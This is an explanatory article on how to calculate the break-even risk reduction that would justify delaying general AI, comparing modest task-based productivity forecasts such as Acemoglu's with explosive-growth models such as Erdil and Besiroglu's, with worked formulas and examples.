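# Modest and explosive AI growth forecasts in calculations of whether to delay general AI

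## What a break-even calculation for delaying AI involves

A break-even calculation for delaying AI weighs what people would give up by waiting for general AI against the risk of catastrophe that waiting might remove. General AI means AI that can do most of the work people do. Narrow AI handles one limited task, such as predicting protein shapes or reading scans. In the worked calculations, a catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills everyone.

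The calculation gives the break-even risk reduction, which is the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which a delay's benefit equals its cost. It is measured in percentage points, so a fall from 5% to 4% counts as one point. In the simplest version, a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.01 points to break even under one published growth forecast and by about 10 points under another. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk by half a point should therefore wait under the first forecast and launch under the second, even though their view of the danger is the same.

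The spread comes from differing estimates of the benefit. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07% to 30%. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that much of the disagreement arises because forecasters with high figures assume general AI that goes on to improve itself, while those with low figures consider only recent models.

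### The decision

The calculation compares launching general AI now, meaning as soon as developers can build it, with launching it some years later at a lower risk of catastrophe. In both cases, people keep using narrow AI and existing models.

Real proposals are roughly like this. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers recommend, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at virtually everything) from 2030 to 2040 without banning it. Writing about the plan in July 2026, a columnist at the news outlet Semafor argued that, given enough data centres, current AI would drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately.

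If that is right, a delay loses less than it first appears to. The loss is the difference between what general AI would deliver and what existing systems would deliver anyway, which is hard to measure. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked forum readers to imagine a stop to frontier training in which teams could still fine-tune released models with perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power each year, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. Guthmann asked how much growth the world would lose over one year or five, and had seen no great analysis of the question.

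A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *financial costs of an ai pause*, models a pause using an adjustable estimate of the unknown share of AI's near-term value that depends on new frontier training runs. Raising that share from a quarter to four fifths deepens the modelled immediate fall in the S&P 500 stock index from 22.2% to 31.2%. Stock prices are a poor measure of welfare, but the model shows that the cost of a pause can vary greatly depending on how much value people can still get from existing AI models.

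### Delaying is different from never launching

Some of the best-known numbers in this literature answer another question, namely whether to launch now or never. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the plainest example. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

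(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. That 97% is a go/no-go cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching now beats never launching.

A risk below such a cutoff makes launching now better than never launching, but waiting may be better still. If the risk is 20%, far below the cutoff, then on Bostrom's assumptions launching now gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life per person, vastly more than never launching would. Suppose a year's wait would lower the risk to 15%. About one person in 40 dies in the meantime, and the expectation becomes roughly 0.975 × 0.85 × 1,400, or 1,160 years. Bostrom also separates the two questions, turning after the go/no-go model to timing, where each year of waiting lowers the risk of the launch but leaves people exposed to ordinary causes of death.

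The Stanford economist Charles Jones also uses a go/no-go cutoff. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares total welfare in a world that adopts AI with welfare in a world that never does, and solves for the one-time extinction risk that makes them equal. Jones grants in the conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that the cutoffs apply from then on. This is a sensible way to combine the two questions, since as long as waiting lowers the risk, the question is whether it lowers it enough to break even, and after that the question is whether to launch AI or give it up.

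### The basic identity

The sum itself is one division:

break-even risk reduction = cost of the delay ÷ loss a catastrophe would cause.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay would cost $1 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy $500 trillion of value. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. If the risk falls from 5% to 4.8%, for example, the expected loss drops from $25 trillion to $24 trillion, which exactly covers the cost of the delay. A fall from 30% to 29.8% would also save $1 trillion. The calculation therefore depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is to begin with, though the reduction may be no easier to estimate.

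The division is an approximation. Let V be the value of the future if a launch now goes well, C the amount a delay takes off it, p₀ the risk of launching now and p₁ the risk of launching later. Launching now is worth (1 − p₀)V and launching later (1 − p₁)(V − C). The two are equal when

p₀ − p₁ = (1 − p₁) × C/V.

The extra factor is needed because a delay deprives people of AI's benefits only if they would have survived to enjoy them. The factor hardly matters when the later risk is a few percent, but it halves the break-even when that risk is 50%. The formula also leaves out the extra years people would live if a catastrophe came later, which are another small point in favour of waiting. For both reasons, the simple division sets the break-even for a delay slightly too high.

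### Measuring the cost

Most forecasts of AI's benefits concern gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. GDP can rise because the same workers and machines produce more, which also raises TFP, or because there are more workers and machines.

The estimated loss from delaying AI depends on whether the calculation uses total factor productivity (TFP) or GDP. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16% if firms add capital in proportion, and by up to 1.4% to 1.56% if they invest as heavily as in earlier waves of automation. But households must consume less to fund the additional investment, so Acemoglu counts no further welfare gain when GDP grows more than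 TFP because the economy uses more capital per unit of output. A delay calculation that used the largest GDP figure would overstate what people lose by waiting.

Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse in these calculations. The median respondent in each of the five groups surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%. The increase is half a percentage point, or 25% of the baseline rate. Forecasters often write it as "0.5%", and a reader who takes that to mean 0.5% of the baseline rate will understate the increase by a factor of fifty.

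The cost of a delay depends mostly on whether AI raises the level of output once or raises its growth rate permanently. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projects something close to a one-time rise. US GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades to less than 0.04. A permanent rise in growth has a small effect at first, but it compounds and eventually adds far more to output. An economy that grows at 3% a year is about 10% larger after ten years than it would have been at 2%, and about 63% larger after fifty.

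A one-year delay shifts each path back by a year. On Arnon's path, each year's output falls short by what AI would have added in that year alone. These shortfalls add up to the final gain, so by 2075 the delay has cost about 3.7% of a single year's GDP. If AI instead makes growth permanently one percentage point faster, the delay leaves output about 1% lower in every later year. Over forty years, the loss is about 40% of a year's GDP, before discounting and without counting the growth of GDP itself. The delay therefore costs about ten times as much as it does on Arnon's path.

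It is disputed whether AI would bring a one-off rise in output or a lasting acceleration in growth. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, sets out the historical case for a one-off rise, which is that electricity and computers made economies permanently richer but growth then returned to trend. The argument for a lasting acceleration is that AI might automate research, so that the supply of new ideas would grow with computing power rather than with the number of human researchers.

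### Measuring the loss

Economists usually express the harm of a catastrophe in dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million when setting safety rules. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's standard example, in which a life is valued at $10 million and avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per head of about $86,000.

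Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this comparison needs some care. The $86,000 is one year's income, while the $10 million values all the life a person has left, perhaps forty years or more. Jones suggests that if the danger comes once in the next ten or twenty years, the $100,000 amounts to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. The cost of a delay must likewise include the losses in every later year, because the VSL it is compared with covers a whole remaining lifetime.

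The VSL is inferred from how people deal with small risks, so it may not apply to large ones. Risks at the low end of the break-even range are small, and avoiding a risk of 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 per person. Avoiding a risk of ten percentage points would be worth $1 million, or nearly twelve years of GDP per person, and nobody has observed ordinary people making that trade. Societies also do not always give up as much as the VSL implies. Jones notes that the United States gave up around 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a risk of that size is worth $30,000 per person, about 35% of GDP per person. Jones does not treat the 4% as the right amount, so the episode is weak evidence against the VSL, but it suggests that the method can call for far larger sacrifices than governments and households have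 made in practice.

The $10 million value of life is also a US figure, although a catastrophe would kill everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending, and suggests as a natural extension that each government act for its own citizens. The worked calculations can follow that approach by comparing the cost of a delay per American with the loss per American. Mixing a worldwide cost with a US value of life would distort the result.

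The calculation starts by estimating AI's benefits, first from the modest growth forecasts and then from the explosive ones. Each estimate is used to work out the cost of a year's delay and the break-even, which is how much the delay would have to reduce risk to be worth that cost. Two corrections follow, one for the falling value of extra income as people get richer, the other for longer lives and future generations. The remaining steps are to match risks to forecasts, combine forecasts that disagree, and ask whether any delay could reduce risk enough to break even.

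## Taking the benefit figure from modest productivity forecasts

Modest forecasts start from single tasks. Researchers measure how much faster a call-centre agent or a programmer works with AI, estimate how much of the economy is work that AI could speed up similarly, and multiply the two. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and find it in most studies that forecast AI's effect over the coming decade. The results still range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra annual growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour).

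The 0.12 figure is Acemoglu's. Several of the higher figures come from the same multiplication with different inputs, so the steps behind Acemoglu's 0.66% rise in TFP also show what a rise ten times as large would require.

### Hulten's theorem

To get from tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When one activity becomes slightly cheaper, the effect on TFP is

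percentage rise in TFP = the activity's share of GDP × percentage fall in its cost.

Suppose that handling insurance claims makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper. Handling the same claims then frees labour and equipment worth 0.2% of GDP (10% of 2%) to produce something else. If AI makes many activities cheaper at once, the total gain is the sum of these savings.

Impressive tools can therefore have small effects on an economy. Halving the cost of an activity that makes up 0.2% of GDP adds only 0.1% to GDP, half as much as the less impressive improvement in claims handling. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which the price of an activity reflects its cost. It also assumes changes small enough to leave each activity's share of GDP roughly unchanged.

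### Acemoglu's estimate, line by line

Acemoglu needs the share of GDP that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving on that share. Each is the product of two other numbers.

The first input is exposure. Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in American occupations by how much of each a language model could do. The tasks that Acemoglu counts as exposed make up 19.9% of GDP.

Firms will not automate all exposed tasks, because building and running a system can cost more than paying people. For this second input, Acemoglu uses a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that at current costs the technology would pay for itself in 23% of the tasks it could do. He applies that fraction to all exposed tasks, which gives 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy. He used the same figure in an article for Fortune (2024).

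The third input, the saving on labour, is 27%, the average of results from two experiments. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and professionals doing writing tasks with ChatGPT gained 40%. The fourth input, labour's share of the cost of the exposed work, is 57%. A 27% saving on 57% of the cost lowers the whole cost by 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by an average saving of 15.4% gives 0.71%, a figure from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft that people still quote. In the later version, the average saving is a little over 14% and the result is 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years.

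Acemoglu treats even this as an upper limit, because the experiments cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. AI Frontiers gives transcribing audio as an example of an easy task and diagnosing a patient's cough as an example of a hard one. Hard tasks depend heavily on context, and it may be some time before anyone knows whether the answer was right. AI has less to learn from in these tasks, so Acemoglu expects smaller savings. In the draft, allowing for hard tasks lowers the ten-year gain from 0.71% to under 0.55%, which is equivalent to cutting the average saving from 15.4% to about 12%.

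Acemoglu's GDP range of 0.93% to 1.56% also counts the capital that firms add. In a standard growth model where capital keeps pace with output, the rise in GDP equals the rise in TFP divided by labour's share of income. Dividing 0.66% by 0.57 gives 1.16%, the top of Acemoglu's range without an investment boom. Over ten years, that is about 0.12 points a year, which explains the figure Haskel and Corrado list for the estimate. They count labour productivity, which rises when workers have more equipment.

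### What changes the answer

Arnon, at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from Acemoglu's formula and reaches a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from how they read the exposure ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all. They scored these categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As Arnon explains, Acemoglu reads the scores as percentages, so he treats a task in the middle category as one where AI can do exactly half the work. He counts a task as exposed only if AI can do more than half, which excludes the whole category.

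Arnon goes back to the original definitions, gives the middle category a weight of 70%, and finds that 40% of GDP is exposed. Putting 40% into Acemoglu's formula and changing nothing else raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 1.3%. Arnon's case is stronger because the category definitions are explicit, and even using the raw scores as weights, without dropping any category, gives an exposed share of about 38%.

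Arnon's other changes matter more in later decades. Savings on labour grow from 25% to 40%, and the share of GDP that AI affects grows from just under 10% to around 15%. But adoption takes time, so AI adds only 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. Spreading the 1.5% evenly over the decade would overstate what people lose in the first years of a delay.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and change three of the four inputs:

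0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

This is almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. The higher exposure triples the result, the larger share worth automating slightly more than doubles it, and the larger saving raises it by half.

The evidence for the three changes is uneven. The 60% exposure comes from a study of the abilities jobs require, not the tasks people do. It is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. Their case for the 50% is stronger. Acemoglu's 23% implies that AI will get no cheaper to use for ten years, and it comes from computer vision, where progress has been slower than in language. In Svanberg and colleagues' projections, the share worth automating reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, in line with the recent trend in the price of computing, and about 80% if costs halve every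 year.

The larger saving depends on adding a third experiment, in which programmers using an AI coding tool gained 56%. Aghion and Bunel say Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrowly defined. They also use the customer-service gain after several months, about 25%, instead of the 14% in the first month. That seems reasonable for a ten-year forecast, since workers will have time to learn.

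Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year when they use the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. Combining the better-supported inputs, which are Arnon's 40% exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50% worth automating and Acemoglu's 27% labour saving, the formula gives 3.1% over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year.

That is close to the low end of an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The forecast combines estimated gains in each industry with a model of how industries buy from one another.

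In Filippucci and colleagues' lowest scenario, 23% of firms adopt AI, which matches Acemoglu's 23%, yet the gain of about 2.5% over ten years is nearly four times as large as his. A factor of two comes from the larger saving they assume. They take AI to make exposed tasks 30% more productive and count all of it towards TFP, whereas Acemoglu applies the saving only to labour and gets 14%. The reason, given in Filippucci, Gal and colleagues' *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, is that workers who finish sooner also use their computers and offices for less time. The rest of the gap comes from a broader measure of exposure, which includes any task that people can do significantly faster with AI, and from industries passing on lower costs to their customers. In the higher scenario, 40% of firms adopt AI, and software built on top of language models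 makes more tasks suitable for it.

| Forecast | Exposed share | Share adopted or worth automating | Saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of GDP | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% of GDP | 23%, rising | 25% of labour cost, rising | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, low | varies by industry | 23% | 30%, all inputs | about 2.5% | 0.25 |
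| Filippucci and colleagues, high | wider, varies by industry | 40% | 30%, all inputs | about 6% | 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% of tasks | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 6.8% | 0.68 |

The OECD model also relaxes Hulten's assumption that industries' shares of GDP stay constant. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and unless customers buy a great deal more, it shrinks as a share of the economy. TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of output fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Economists call the resulting drag on growth the Baumol effect. It could also limit AI's contribution to growth if the gains stay concentrated in fields such as finance and software.

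Economists also disagree about how to convert time saved into productivity. In the appendix to a 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues point out that someone who takes 40% less time over each task can do 67% more tasks in an hour, and that both Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, therefore understate the gain by entering 40%. The 40% figure applies if a firm needs only the same number of reports as before and so saves that share of its writers' time, while the 67% figure applies if it wants as many reports as its writers can now produce. Converting all the experiments to output per hour raises the average gain from 37% to 57%, or from 31% to 41% without the coding studies. Filippucci and colleagues keep 30% as a cautious assumption.

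### What the formula leaves out

All of these figures describe doing existing work more cheaply. Arnon's projection leaves out changes in product quality, new products, new kinds of work, and any effect of AI on innovation. The exposure ratings are also limited to language models as of 2023.

Acemoglu left these out deliberately. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the four channels in his framework: AI might take over people's tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, or create new tasks. The 0.66% covers only the first two. Acemoglu leaves out scientific breakthroughs because large ones seem unlikely to reach the economy within ten years. Some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, may raise GDP while making people worse off. A cost-benefit calculation should not count delaying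 those tasks as a loss.

Acemoglu also doubts that better AI will spread quickly into harder work. He wrote in Fortune that doctors could use it for diagnosis and prescribing, but only if models became much more reliable.

Critics reply that the omitted channels may be worth more than the included ones, especially the lasting acceleration that could follow if AI speeds up research. This is why Aghion and Bunel say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while its use was spreading. The electric dynamo made many further inventions possible, and the microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

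This does not establish how much to add to the forecast, and Aghion and Bunel do not quantify the research channel. They note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but that somebody still has to test them in a laboratory. They also see a risk of lower growth, because a few large firms control much of the data and computing power and could keep out competitors. Computers and smartphones did not prevent a sharp fall in US growth after the early 2000s. According to an abstract on the American Economic Association's website, generative AI will raise productivity growth only if it contributes more than earlier information technology, whose gains are already part of the trend.

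Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast by comparing AI with earlier technologies instead of analysing tasks. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, 1.3 points. These figures include the gains from any new products and better methods those technologies brought. But the method assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is the main point in dispute.

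Acemoglu's argument about science is reasonable over ten years, but weaker over the longer periods that matter for a permanent loss. His reliance on 2023 models is harder to defend, because AI has improved a great deal since then. Better models could raise every input except labour's share of costs. Even so, if every task in the economy were exposed and worth automating, a 27% saving on labour would add only 15.4% to TFP in ten years, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. Much faster growth would require AI to do whole jobs at a small fraction of today's cost, or to speed up invention, without weak links (tasks essential to production) holding back output.

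### Evidence from 2026

The newest forecasts using this approach have risen somewhat. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate gains for 65 US industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, compared with 0.6 in their 2024 paper. Aghion and Bunel, in *What AI means for growth and jobs*, repeat their historical estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points. The US Congressional Budget Office is more cautious. Its February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 points a year for AI, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

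In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that US labour productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. A small set of industries accounts for most of the gain. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI adoption explains little of the overall change. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no sign of AI in the national statistics, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data.

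*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) gives technology a larger role. Software products and software research contributed half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, and half of the 1.2-point increase in annual growth compared with the previous five years. Their contribution to that increase was 0.6 points a year, around five times Acemoglu's forecast for labour productivity. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and much software has nothing to do with AI. If AI were responsible for even a fifth of the 0.6 points, Acemoglu's forecast would already have come true.

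National data are better at ruling out large effects than small ones. An extra 0.1 points of growth a year is hard to distinguish from data revisions and ordinary fluctuations. A few years of strong growth would make it harder to argue that AI will add nothing, but they could not show whether Acemoglu's figure or Arnon's is right.

A productivity gain on one task can also shrink before it reaches the finished product. A software team that writes code faster may still have to wait for reviews, tests and decisions about what to build. For example, AI might double the amount of code a firm's programmers write but raise the number of finished releases by only 30%.

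The 30% would be the better guide for a forecast, because customers use finished software, not lines of code. If such gaps proved common, they would most weaken estimates that take their savings from timed coding exercises. Without the coding experiment, Aghion and Bunel's average saving would fall from 40% to about 33%, and their forecast from 0.68 to about 0.56 points a year. The OECD forecasts would be less affected, because they already assume a task-level gain of only 30%.

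### Mistaking a ten-year total for an annual rate

The most common error with these forecasts is to read a ten-year total as a yearly rate. AI Frontiers makes this error when comparing Acemoglu's 0.71% with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek, in which GDP growth reaches 18% a year. The article calls this a 25-fold difference, which is 18 divided by 0.71. But Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, so the difference is about 250-fold.

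Even the corrected comparison is rough. The 18% is total GDP growth, including growth that would happen without AI, while the 0.07 is only AI's contribution to TFP. Subtracting a normal growth rate of 2% lowers the ratio to about 225. Comparing totals for the decade raises the ratio instead, because growth compounds. An economy that grew 18% a year for ten years would become 5.2 times as large, a gain of more than 420%.

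The mistake is easy to make because the two sorts of figure can look alike. Acemoglu's result is 0.66% over a decade and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68 points a year, so a reader who missed the units would think they agreed. When Acemoglu's draft came out, the economist Tyler Cowen warned readers of the blog Marginal Revolution that its 0.71% rise in TFP was for the whole decade. Cowen added that a 0.71-point increase in the growth rate would have been a plausible estimate. Some forecasts include both sorts of figure. Cunningham (2025) summarises a 2023 Goldman Sachs report in which generative AI raises global GDP by 7% in total and annual US labour productivity growth by 1.5 points.

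A second mismatch can remain even when all the figures are annual. Cunningham lists Arnon's forecast at 0.15 points and the OECD's at 0.4 to 1.3, but Arnon's is for TFP and the OECD's is for labour productivity. In the OECD's 2024 estimates, labour productivity rises about one and a half times as much as TFP, so 1.3 points of labour productivity is roughly 0.9 points of TFP, the same as the top of the 2026 estimate.

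Acemoglu's 0.66% is a total gain over ten years. Entering it as a yearly gain makes both the estimated loss from a delay and the break-even risk reduction ten times too large. The central estimates range from about 0.07 to about 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year for roughly a decade, after which output stays higher but growth returns to near its old rate. The forecasts mostly describe tools that firms can already buy, so how much of this gain a delay of general AI would forfeit is a separate question.

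## Taking the benefit figure from explosive-growth forecasts

The modest forecasts estimate how much people gain from using AI tools. The explosive-growth forecasts assume general AI, which could replace workers entirely and be produced in any quantity the economy could pay for.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if a year's world output is more than 30% above its highest earlier level. They measure from the earlier peak so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count as explosive growth. At 30% growth a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

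### How the growth loop works

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but it cannot do the same with people. Each new machine therefore adds less than the last, because there are too few people to work with it. General AI would remove that limit in four steps:

1. AI does the work of people, so firms can get more labour by buying more chips.
2. The extra labour produces more goods and services.
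3. Firms spend part of the extra output on still more AI and machines.
4. Some of the AI does research, and the new ideas make all the labour and machines more productive.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of AI that can do essentially all work and found that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without the fourth step. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

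AI workers would also have to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap in a model with no new ideas at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI that does one person's work ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, using an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and the chip prices of 2023. Investing 20% of output would then be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

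If the brain performs ten times as much computation as estimated, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years, which would offset the tenfold increase in roughly eight years. They also left out robots. An industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and adding that to the cost of every AI worker would raise the required investment to more than 80% of output. However, mass production could make robots much cheaper, and office work doesn't require them.

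### When growth keeps accelerating

Adding research to the model requires two equations. Output is

Y = A × K^β,

where A is total factor productivity, which rises with new ideas, and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. The exponent β describes how output responds to more machines. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. New ideas come from research:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^φ.

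Here R is the amount spent on research, λ is how much extra spending helps, and φ is how quickly ideas get harder to find as people discover the easy ones. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ/φ + β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy from a study by Bloom and colleagues. Growth then accelerates if β is above 0.68, because the sum of β and λ/φ is greater than 1. If people must still do most of the work, β is closer to capital's share of income, about a third, and the sum is less than 1.

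To illustrate the difference with a small simulation, suppose investment adds 20% to K and research adds 4% to A in the first year. After that, investment and research each take a constant share of output, with λ = 1 and φ = 3. The starting values are invented and high enough to make the pattern visible within five years.

| Growth of output | AI does all work, including research (β = 1) | AI does all work, but no new ideas (β = 1) | People still needed (β = 0.35) |
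|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 24.8% | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| Year 2 | 26.2% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| Year 3 | 27.7% | 20.0% | 9.8% |
| Year 4 | 29.5% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| Year 5 | 31.5% | 20.0% | 9.0% |
| Output after five years (start = 100) | 342 | 249 | 160 |

Growth is fast because machines replace labour, and it accelerates because of research. Each new idea lets the existing machines produce more, so the next round of investment is larger relative to the stock of machines. If production still needs people, growth slows every year, even though the economy starts with the same burst of investment and research.

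### The main forecasts

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy did much to popularise the 30% threshold. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, Davidson put a 30% probability on explosive growth this century, if developers build sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

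These probabilities are further apart than they look, because Davidson's 30% assumes that the AI arrives, while Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds already allow for the chance that it does not. Their probability of explosive growth conditional on widespread automation must therefore be at least 50%. A user who multiplied their even odds by a separate probability of general AI arriving would count the doubt about its arrival twice.

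Growth can also far exceed any rate in the historical record without reaching 30%. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is associated with growth of up to about 18% a year, which AI Frontiers compared with Acemoglu's figure. At 18%, output doubles about every four years.

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a simulator rather than a single forecast. It links computing power, better algorithms and automation to output, and users can change its settings to explore different paths for AI and the economy. A growth rate taken from GATE therefore means little without the settings that produced it.

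*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into fields that help one another. Better software, for instance, can speed up research on chips. This feedback loop between fields combines with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

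No economy can grow infinitely fast, so a result like this means the model has left out whatever would eventually stop the growth. A break-even calculation cannot use an infinite benefit, so anyone who takes a forecast from the simulation must decide how fast growth could get and for how long.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds concern what AI can do, and GDP might respond much more slowly. They also add little independent support to the six-year simulation, because they draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who both worked on the simulation.

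Some forecasters have brought their dates forward. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel they thought AGI was another three decades away. In an earlier discussion at Epoch AI, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial growth, while his colleague Barnett expected 10 to 15.

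Erdil also gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. In that scenario, AI improves AI software so quickly on a fixed stock of chips that perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Neither figure is a GDP forecast, but under Erdil's new median, the benefits would start about 15 years earlier.

### Weak links

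Tom Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper both assume AI that can replace people in most or all work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, examine what happens while some tasks still depend on people. They combine tasks into output with

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the amount done of task i, αᵢ is the task's importance, and Z covers other sources of productivity. Machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, and unlimited amounts of the others cannot make up for its absence.

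Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, designing houses and building them, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises by 82%. If design becomes infinitely productive, output only doubles, because there are no more builders than before.

In general, if AI does a set of tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

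(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks made up. Software is about 2% of US GDP. Infinite software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred 0.3. They also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. That would raise GDP by just under a fifth at 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to more than three times its level at 0.75.

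Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar result from Jones's latest essay, a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour. In that essay, however, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With a share that large, the formula gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2, so much more automation can produce a similar gain if the bottleneck is stronger.

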